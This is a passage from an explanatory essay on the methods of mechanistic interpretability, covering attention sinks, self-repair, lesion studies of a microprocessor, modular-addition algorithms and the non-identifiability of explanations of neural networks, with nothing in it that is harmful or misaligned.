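Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of softmax, the formula that converts a head's scores into shares of attention. If a head gives ten tokens a score of −5 each, their shares add up to 100% under the ordinary formula but only about 6% under the new one. In models that differed only in this formula, the first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, with no loss of performance. In another experiment, they let the first ten tokens attend to one another in both directions. The model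 still developed an attention sink, but at the fifth token.

A small change to the formula removes the sinks without making the network worse, so they look like a clear case of a process artefact. But the same result also suggests that sinks have a function, because the new formula gives a head another way to do nothing, and a network with that alternative no longer needs a sink.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, supports this with a proof. In his task, a network must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and output zero everywhere else. His argument for a single layer is roughly:

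1. Away from the trigger, the layer's output has to be zero, although its attention must add up to 1.
2. If it attended to ordinary tokens there, it would have to turn their contents into almost nothing.
3. It would then be unable to report those contents at the trigger.
4. So it must put nearly all its attention on the start marker, which has no contents to report.

In a network with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink. Ran-Milo also proved that a form of attention whose shares needn't add up to 1 can do the task without a sink, and the networks he trained behaved as predicted. The task is artificial, but it resembles what one head does in the language model Gemma 7B. Federico Barbero and colleagues described this head in 2025. It responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

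Some attention heads that look idle aren't waiting for a trigger. Some transformers use ALiBi, a method that gives each head a fixed penalty for attending to distant tokens. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) argues that these penalties shape how the heads behave, and that the network didn't need to learn that behaviour.

### Are massive activations there to make the sinks?

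Tokens that serve as sinks often also contain **massive activations**, a few values in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than usual. Unlike the coordinates that Macocco and colleagues studied, these are enormous only for a few tokens, mainly in the middle layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they form. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks of calculation adds the huge values and the 62nd cancels them.

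Each block first rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard overall magnitude, so a massive activation leaves the other values close to zero. Suppose the list has 4,096 values of about 1, and one of them jumps to 3,000. After rescaling, the huge value is about 64 and the others are about 0.02, so the block receives nearly the same input whatever the text was. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as working like extra built-in parameters, which attention heads can use to produce attention sinks.

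This suggests a design in which the network creates a massive activation to produce a sink. The order in which the two appear is at least consistent with that. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and one layer before it in Pythia, though in Llama they appear together.

But massive activations and attention sinks can occur separately. Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation and suppressed the massive activations, while the sinks remained. Kaul and colleagues removed the sinks, and large values persisted in the residual stream. Sun and colleagues also found that suppressing either one didn't make the model worse at predicting text. They concluded that the two occur together mainly because of how engineers arrange the normalisation, although each affects how the finished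 network works. Sinks, for example, make some heads concentrate on nearby words.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that training relies on the large values to rescale other signals. Building a replacement for this rescaling into the architecture made the values much smaller. The altered softmax provided the same kind of evidence. If a feature disappears when engineers provide its supposed function in another way, that supports the claim about its function, but it also shows that the feature itself wasn't essential.

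Training a network without a feature is different from removing the feature afterwards. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a method that saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. Keeping full precision for the few tokens with extreme values recovers much of the lost accuracy. So an existing model can depend heavily on tokens that a differently built model wouldn't need.

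### Do networks contain spare parts?

When researchers disabled the main heads in GPT-2's naming circuit, backup heads took over some of the work. An engineer would recognise this as redundancy, like a second pump on a ship. The researchers who found the backup heads suggested that they might result from **dropout**, a training method that randomly switches off some of the network's activity at each step. This is plausible because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and a network that relied on a single head would often have failed.

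In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested a language model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss. So dropout can't be the whole explanation for this compensation, although it might make the effect stronger.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda looked for the same effect in several model families, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. The effect was widespread but unreliable. The other parts usually made up for only some of what was lost, and on some texts they overcorrected. Someone designing a backup system would presumably want it to be more dependable.

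Some of the repair comes from normalisation rather than from a spare part. The network normalises the residual stream just before making its prediction. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation then enlarges everything that is left. Suppose a head contributes 3 units towards the right answer, and the other parts contribute 1 unit towards it and 4 in an unrelated direction. The total has a length of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66, so after normalisation the score for the right answer is 4/5.66 ≈ 0.71, of which the head supplied 3/5.66 ≈ 0.53. Without the head, the length falls to √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12 and the score to 1/4.12 ≈ 0.24. The score has dropped by about 0.46 instead of 0.53, so normalisation has repaired about 12% of the damage. Rushing and Nanda found that it could repair up to about 30% of a head's direct effect.

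*Copy Suppression* identified another source of self-repair, the head that discourages GPT-2 from repeating words. If a researcher disables the heads that copy "Mary", this head has less to suppress, so it pushes against "Mary" less. It is doing the same job as before, although it seems to be helping to replace the missing heads. *Copy Suppression* estimated that this explained 39% of the self-repair in the naming task.

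Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that contributed to self-repair, but they considered it a mystery why self-repair happens. One possibility they discussed is that each layer makes a small correction to the prediction so far, so when an earlier layer does its work badly, later layers have more to correct. Self-repair would then be a consequence of how the network normally works, with no part kept in reserve.

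Self-repair makes ablation harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats it as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares self-repair with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Someone who tested only the recovered birds might conclude that the region had nothing to do with singing. The immediate disruption could also mislead, because it may partly reflect the shock to other regions.

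There is good evidence that later parts of a network often compensate for a missing attention head, but much weaker evidence that training kept any of those parts *because* they compensate. Nobody removes heads in normal use, so a model trained without dropout would seem to gain nothing from keeping a head purely as a spare. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout would show how much of the redundancy dropout adds.

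## Do the usual methods recover the workings of systems already understood?

Researchers often can't tell how badly a method such as ablation has misled them, because they don't know how the system works. They can find out by trying the method on a system people already understand.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik applied his field's usual methods to a radio in a thought experiment. He imagined biologists trying to repair one, knowing only that it is a box that should play music. They buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. They also shoot radios with metal particles and study the ones that stop playing.

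One researcher finds that a radio's music depends on a particular wire. The wire leads to a long metal object, which the team names the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere then finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and the two groups argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object matters. An engineer would presumably recognise the two objects as aerials for different wavebands. The experimental results were correct but looked contradictory to people who didn't know what an aerial does.

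Lazebnik thought the biologists could replace a visibly burnt part in the radio, but would probably fail if the parts were intact and only needed tuning. He blamed the language biologists use to describe systems. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the quantities needed to calculate what a radio will do, while a biologist's diagram mostly shows arrows between proteins.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, from 2014, has a similar story. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly works out that the video card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the computer produces a picture.

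### Is there a Donkey Kong transistor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the experiment on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip that powered the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the 6502 and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated each game as a behaviour.

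The researchers knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two small stores called registers. The adding unit is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

To imitate brain damage, they forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game:

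| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip came out in 1975 and Donkey Kong in 1981, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed wasn't put there for the game, though somebody who found it might call it the Donkey Kong transistor. It helps with some simple operation, such as adding. Perhaps Donkey Kong uses an instruction before its first frame that the other two games don't need until later.

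The transistor has a function in Cummins's sense, because it contributes to the chip's capacity to start Donkey Kong. But that contribution doesn't explain why the transistor is there or predict which other games need it. The test also doesn't show that the 1,565 transistors whose removal did no harm are useless. It stopped at the first frame, and some of them might matter during play.

Jonas and Kording also recorded when each transistor switched on, much as neuroscientists record when a nerve cell fires. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness, and they thought the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. A neuroscientist who found a nerve cell with the same pattern might take it for a brightness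 detector.

Weak correlations between most pairs of transistors suggest that they act independently, but in a sample of 64, this assumption very poorly predicted how often many would switch on together. Nerve cells show the same pattern, and researchers often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. The average activity of whole regions of the chip also had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were side effects of the computation.

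Some methods found real structure. When Jonas and Kording sorted part of the chip's transistors by their connections, the groups partly matched real roles, such as storing information, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. They also tested whether the past activity of one region helped to predict another's. The test correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

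Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many parts with a few shared patterns. They compared six patterns with 25 signals that they already knew were important. One pattern followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but neither explains how the chip adds two numbers. They also needed the list of known signals to recognise these patterns, and they had chosen six because that number gave the most interpretable results.

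### Was the chip a fair test?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading". The same chip can run many different programs, whereas a brain's connections change as it learns. Brains also have far more redundancy. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, was more sympathetic and agreed that current methods might never show how the brain computes.

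The separation of program and machine is probably the more serious difference. SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blog post, points out that damage to one brain region very often removes a specific ability, which did not happen with the chip. The redundancy of brains helps Sejnowski's side less, because it should make the effects of damage *harder* to interpret.

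Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, objected that the simulation ran each game for ten seconds with nobody playing, which they didn't consider behaviour. They argued that an engineer copying the machine would first study what the game requires, such as how the characters move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip meets those requirements.

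This inference from goal to part might not have worked well here, because the rules of Donkey Kong are in the program. Even somebody who knew the game perfectly would find no part of the chip that makes the barrels roll. SelfAwarePatterns makes a better suggestion, which is to damage transistors and test general abilities such as adding, comparing and storing numbers. A broken adder would then show up as a failure to add. Jonas and Kording had similarly said that lesions would be more informative if they could make the chip repeat a single operation.

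Krakauer and colleagues have a stronger case with animals. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could locate a sound from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Signals from each ear would travel along paths with different delays to cells that respond only when both signals arrive together. Researchers later found largely this arrangement in barn owls, but gerbils use a different mechanism to solve the same problem. Researchers could work out what to look for by analysing the task, but not which animals would have it.

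In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster thinks that better experiments would have recovered the chip's design. A researcher could set the inputs of a few transistors, watch the output and identify a logic gate, then do the same with larger groups. A gate with two inputs has only four cases to test. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and a carried digit has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, which is manageable in a simulation. But the researcher would need to know which transistors belong together. Benster accepts that nobody knows what the corresponding modules of a brain are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy of modules.

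Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers trained networks to chips for testing methods. Trained networks resemble brains more closely, and researchers can observe and change every part. Lindsay even considers it an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works, because researchers who already know the answer may steer towards it and credit the method. Lindsay would instead judge an explanation by whether it correctly predicts the results of further experiments.

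Some of the most useful examples are small networks trained on mathematical tasks. Researchers know the goal exactly and can check every possible question, but they have to discover the method the network uses.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. This is **modular addition**, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed limit. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that a small transformer had learned to do it with what researchers now call the "clock" algorithm. For 10 + 3 on a clock face, it works like this:

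1. Place each number on a circle, 30° apart. The number 10 is at 300°, and 3 is at 90°.
2. Add the angles. The result is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.
3. Read off the number at 30°, which is 1.

The network stores each angle *x* as a pair of coordinates, (cos *x*, sin *x*), so it can't simply add the angles. It has to multiply coordinates:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

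sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The coordinates of 10 are about (0.5, −0.87), and those of 3 are (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 30°.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add with 59 numbers instead of 12. In one network, they fixed the attention so that it couldn't help with the multiplication. The network still learned the task, but with a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza":

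1. Place each number on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. For 10 and 3, the average is about (0.25, 0.07), which is inside the circle in the direction of 15°.
3. Double the angle to get 30°, the position of 1.

The method has to double the angle because 6 + 7 also makes 1 on a clock face, but those two points average to 195°. Doubling that gives 390°, which is again 30°. The averages for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each answer has two opposite slices of the pizza. The method needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from the network's neurons.

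However, the average of any two exactly opposite points is the centre of the circle, so on a clock face 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 would look identical, although the answers are 12 and 2. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so. The network reduced the problem by using several circles that put the numbers in different orders. It answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

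The two algorithms also predict different scores for a possible answer *c*. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores from one circle are:

clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The clock formula always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The pizza formula gives it 0.26 for 10 + 3 but 0.97 for 6 + 7, because 6 and 7 are closer together. The fixed-attention network's scores also depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, which would have looked like a good fit without the pizza formula for comparison.

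Zhong and colleagues also found three extra circles in the network's embeddings, which by themselves reached an accuracy of only 16.7%. They conjectured that these circles had developed early in training to help with nearly opposite pairs, and that weight decay had later removed most of their influence. If so, the extra circles are vestiges, and someone who inferred the network's method from its clearly visible circles would overestimate their importance.

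### Are they really different algorithms?

Zhong and colleagues checked the network's output for every possible input and established that it doubled the angle, but they didn't explain how its neurons did this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains it by treating the layer as a way of approximating an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle, and the total comes close to the required value.

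*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead describes both algorithms more abstractly. It relates them to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which some pairs of remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, each number on a clock face has a unique pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 10 the remainders are 1 and 2, and for 3 they are 0 and 3. Adding the corresponding remainders gives 1 and 5, and the 5 becomes 1 after division by 4. The only number on the clock with remainders 1 and 1 is 1, so again 10 + 3 = 1.

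This can't work exactly with 59 numbers because 59 is prime, but the paper finds that groups of neurons approximate it. In one group, the activity repeats about every 3.93 numbers (59/15), so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four places away. Each group narrows down the possible answers, and together the groups leave only one. The paper reports this in both clock and pizza networks, and finds that reordering the inputs makes pizza neurons look almost identical to simpler ones.

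In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied whole groups of neurons in hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with fixed and trainable attention use the same algorithm after all.

Part of this disagreement is about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Both networks can combine approximate remainders even though one is much less confident when the numbers are far apart. That difference matters for predicting which sums are hard for a network, but it may not matter for describing what the networks have in common.

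Someone who knew the goal could tell which answer was correct for every pair of numbers, but not how the network reached it. They would also have had no reason to expect the three extra circles.

### Three explanations of the same shuffle

Modular addition is a simple case of **group composition**, in which two operations combine to make a third. A harder case is shuffling five cards, which can be rearranged in 120 ways. Doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle, and the network has to output that shuffle for each of the 14,400 possible pairs.

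Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued that networks use a general method in which they learn such matrices, multiply them and compare the result with every possible answer. The researchers found the expected patterns in the weights and outputs, and removing those patterns damaged performance.

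Dashiell Stander, Qinan Yu and colleagues studied very similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. A **coset** is a particular kind of set of operations, such as the 24 shuffles of five cards that move the first card to third place. If one shuffle moves the first card to third place and the next moves whatever card is third to fifth, together they move the first card to fifth. A network could combine many such facts without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues traced this method through individual neurons and tested it by intervening on the networks.

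The earlier evidence couldn't rule this out, because the two methods can produce the same mathematical patterns. Suppose a network multiplies the simplest matrices for the shuffles and scores each answer using the trace, a standard comparison. The score is the number of cards that the answer puts in the right place, so the correct shuffle scores 5 and one with two cards swapped scores 3. A network that used cosets to work out where each card goes and then counted the matches would give the same scores.

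Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues re-examined such networks in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They found that both explanations had missed structure that makes a change to either input produce approximately the corresponding change in the output. They then tried to turn each explanation into a mathematical proof that the network would be accurate. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should allow a proof that takes less calculation than checking every pair of inputs.

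With the new explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained on five-card shuffles, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee, but they could still be partly true, and Wu and colleagues presented their work as a step towards unifying them. For the other 55% of the networks, the explanation might be incomplete, or the proof might give too low a bound on accuracy.

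All three teams knew the goal perfectly, and the networks performed it almost without error. The goal told them that the network must somehow combine the two shuffles, but matrices and cosets were both sensible ways to do that. (Researchers have since counted rival circuits exhaustively in some very small networks.)

### Circuits that researchers put there themselves

Researchers can also build a network that implements a mechanism they have chosen. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting networks have a known circuit, but their weights look very different from those that ordinary training produces.

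Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tried to make more realistic examples in *InterpBench* (2024). Suppose the program counts the letter "a" in a text and reports whether there are more than three. They would assign the count to one part of the network and then train it as follows:

1. Run the network on a text with two "a"s and on another with five.
2. Copy the activity of the counting part from the second run into the first.
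3. Adjust the weights so that the network answers as if the first text had five.
4. Swap the activity of parts outside the circuit in the same way, and train the network not to change its answer.

When researchers have planted a circuit in a network, they can compare it with the circuit a method proposes and count the parts the method missed or wrongly included. With an ordinary network, they can only check whether the proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour being studied.

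*MIB* (2025), by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, is a benchmark that mostly uses ordinary language models but includes one of these networks. In its circuit-finding tests, the best methods either estimated each connection's importance from gradients or learned which connections to keep. In its tests of finding where a model stores a particular quantity, a method trained to look for that quantity did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

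This recalls Jonas and Kording's remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. A method that can find a quantity somebody has already thought of is useful, but it may not help with a mechanism that nobody expects. Planted circuits are also unusually tidy, because training forces each step of the program into its assigned place. A method that succeeds on them could still fail on a network where several steps share the same parts.

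Researchers can test sparse autoencoders even more directly by planting features instead of circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from a known list of features and trained autoencoders to rebuild it. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. Without the original list, a researcher could have measured how much variation the autoencoders reproduced but not how many features they recovered.

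## Why do several explanations fit one network, and why do untrained networks yield explanations too?

When nobody has built a known circuit or list of features into a network, researchers have to judge an explanation by how well it fits. A good fit can mislead them because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, and an explanation may also fit a network that has learned nothing.

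### Every explanation of a very small network

In statistics, **identifiability** means that the available evidence singles out one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks have this property, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

The main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two middle layers of three neurons each.

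Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. In a circuit-first search, they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. In an algorithm-first search, they begin with a procedure that would solve the task and look for its steps inside the network.

For the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit by itself and measured

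circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network agree.

They found 85 circuits with zero error. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activity above 0.3 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only activity above 0.7. Either reading is acceptable as long as the readings of the later neurons fit with it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 acceptable readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

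For the algorithm-first search, the researchers needed procedures that compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To test whether a network follows the first of these procedures, a researcher can use an **interchange intervention**, the kind of swap that InterpBench used in training:

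1. Choose a group of neurons that might store the answer to "is at least one input 1?"
2. Run the network on the inputs 0 and 0, where that answer is no, and on 1 and 0, where it is yes.
3. Copy the activity of the chosen neurons from the second run into the first.
4. Work out what the procedure would now do. At least one input seems to be 1, and they still aren't both 1, so the output should be 1.
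5. Check whether the network's output is also 1.

The **interchange-intervention accuracy** is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the procedure predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two procedures on this network. Both had perfect accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

These totals may exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible if they placed the same procedure in different neurons, but a network might carry out a procedure in more than one place. Many of the 85 circuits must also share parts, since there are only six neurons in the middle layers. Still, the evidence didn't settle which procedure the network used, and choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

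Widening the middle layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some support to Cao and Yamins's argument that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, although many explanations remained.

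Nobody can count every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models might be different, but think someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in them.

### Two ways for the evidence to run out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of non-identifiability. One is **underspecification**, where the observations don't distinguish between several explanations that fit them. Trott's attention heads are an example, because in the test sentences the word that settled the meaning was also the previous word.

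The other cause is **overdetermination**, where the network has more than one mechanism that can perform the same task. GPT-2's backup heads are a partial example.

The XOR network seems to have both problems. It has more than one circuit that can compute XOR on its own, which is overdetermination. Reading the same neuron as either an AND gate or an OR gate looks more like underspecification, because both readings describe the same pattern of activity.

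The two problems need different remedies. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, such as only simple ones, but more than one may still fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so researchers can't use simplicity to choose between them.

When a network's behavior is overdetermined, researchers need experiments that better distinguish between explanations, such as disabling two suspected mechanisms together. Asking fewer questions can't narrow down the explanations, because any that answered all the original questions correctly will also answer the remaining ones correctly.

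### A mapping that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. Interventions seem to offer some protection against them, because the network has to respond as the explanation predicts.

To swap the value of a step, a researcher first has to decide how the network stores it. The simplest assumption is that each step has its own neurons. Researchers now more often use a linear mapping, in which a step can correspond to a direction in the network's activity, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what would happen if the mapping could be any reversible function, however complicated.

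They proved that any algorithm for a task would then match any network that performs the task, under a few assumptions. The most important are that each layer's activity is different for every input, and that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible answer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must be possible to list the inputs, as it is for text. Very roughly, the mapping can work like this:

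1. Use a layer's activity to identify the input.
2. Calculate the value of each step of the chosen algorithm for that input.
3. After a swap, calculate what the algorithm would answer.
4. Choose a pattern of activity that makes the network give that answer.

The mapping is now doing the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem with goals, since any goal can fit the same behaviour if the planner is chosen freely enough.

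A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings on real networks. They used a version of the naming task about Mary and John, and tested an algorithm whose one intermediate step records whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models whose weights were still random. It also matched, less accurately, two trained models that were too small to have learned the task.

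Restricting the mapping restored a difference between trained and untrained networks. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score of a linear mapping roughly followed the model's performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end. The most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, the intermediate steps were harder to find in the last layer with linear mappings, but this difference vanished with flexible ones.

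Allowing only linear mappings is informative only if networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Researchers who impose this limit may therefore miss steps that the network carries out, but if they allow any mapping, they may find steps that it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results more convincing, but admitted that they couldn't justify this formally. Even a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task itself.

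Testing the mapping on new cases gives some protection. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it did badly, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find the step. A flexible mapping that still worked with unfamiliar names would be much better evidence.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

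Some researchers would say that none of this matters as long as an explanation is useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different quantities but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar defence of a method for finding mappings. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and its defenders replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network's behaviour.

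This is a reasonable reply if the researcher says what the explanation is for. Any of the 85 perfect circuits is enough to predict the XOR network's answers. But different circuits leave out different neurons, so which neurons seem necessary depends on which circuit the researcher picks. Explanations that give the same predictions in every case tested so far can also give different predictions in new ones, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations.

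*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that people who believe a network has one true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out, so the dispute does not depend on whether such an algorithm exists.

### Brain activity in a dead fish

An explanation can also fit when there is nothing of the relevant kind to explain. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A standard analysis, reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, found places in the scan where the signal appeared related to the task.

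A typical scan of this kind divides space into about 130,000 small blocks, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each voxel had a one in 1,000 chance of passing the test by luck, about 130 would pass. Statisticians can correct for such *multiple comparisons*, for example by requiring much stronger evidence from each voxel, but Bennett and colleagues complained that investigators often ignored these corrections. The study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about them.

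*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model, whose weights the researchers had set at random. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns of activity related to whether a review was positive. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, several patterns seemed related. The correction would probably remove them, as it did the salmon's.

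But the researchers also trained a **probe**, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activity, and it did better than chance. A correction wouldn't necessarily remove this result, because it may not be luck. Even in a random network, "wonderful" and "awful" produce different activity, so the activity contains real information that a probe can learn to use. This doesn't show that the network had learned to judge reviews.

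A researcher therefore needs to compare a result both with chance and with what the same method produces on a suitable null model, such as the same network with random weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the activity of several versions of the model:

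- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings; and
- a control in which each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

An autoencoder may find tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to describe, so researchers often have another language model describe them. It reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short explanation, such as "words about cooking". A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages are the ones that activated the feature. If its judgments are usually correct, the explanation gets a high score.

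In many comparisons, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Only the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the activity of trained and random models with similar accuracy.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated them. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

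entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *i*. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we might expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, features mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens.

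High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. It was also high in the control, where a token had no consistent embedding for a feature to respond to. The trained models stood out because their later features both responded to a variety of tokens and had explanations that worked.

### What is there to find in a random network?

The explanations for a random network's features needn't be false. If a feature responds only to "bank", then "responds to the word 'bank'" is a perfectly good description of it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose that an input *x* is a combination of just two patterns out of many:

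*x* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂

If a layer multiplies this by a table of random weights *W*, the result is

*Wx* = *z*₁(*Wd*₁) + *z*₂(*Wd*₂).

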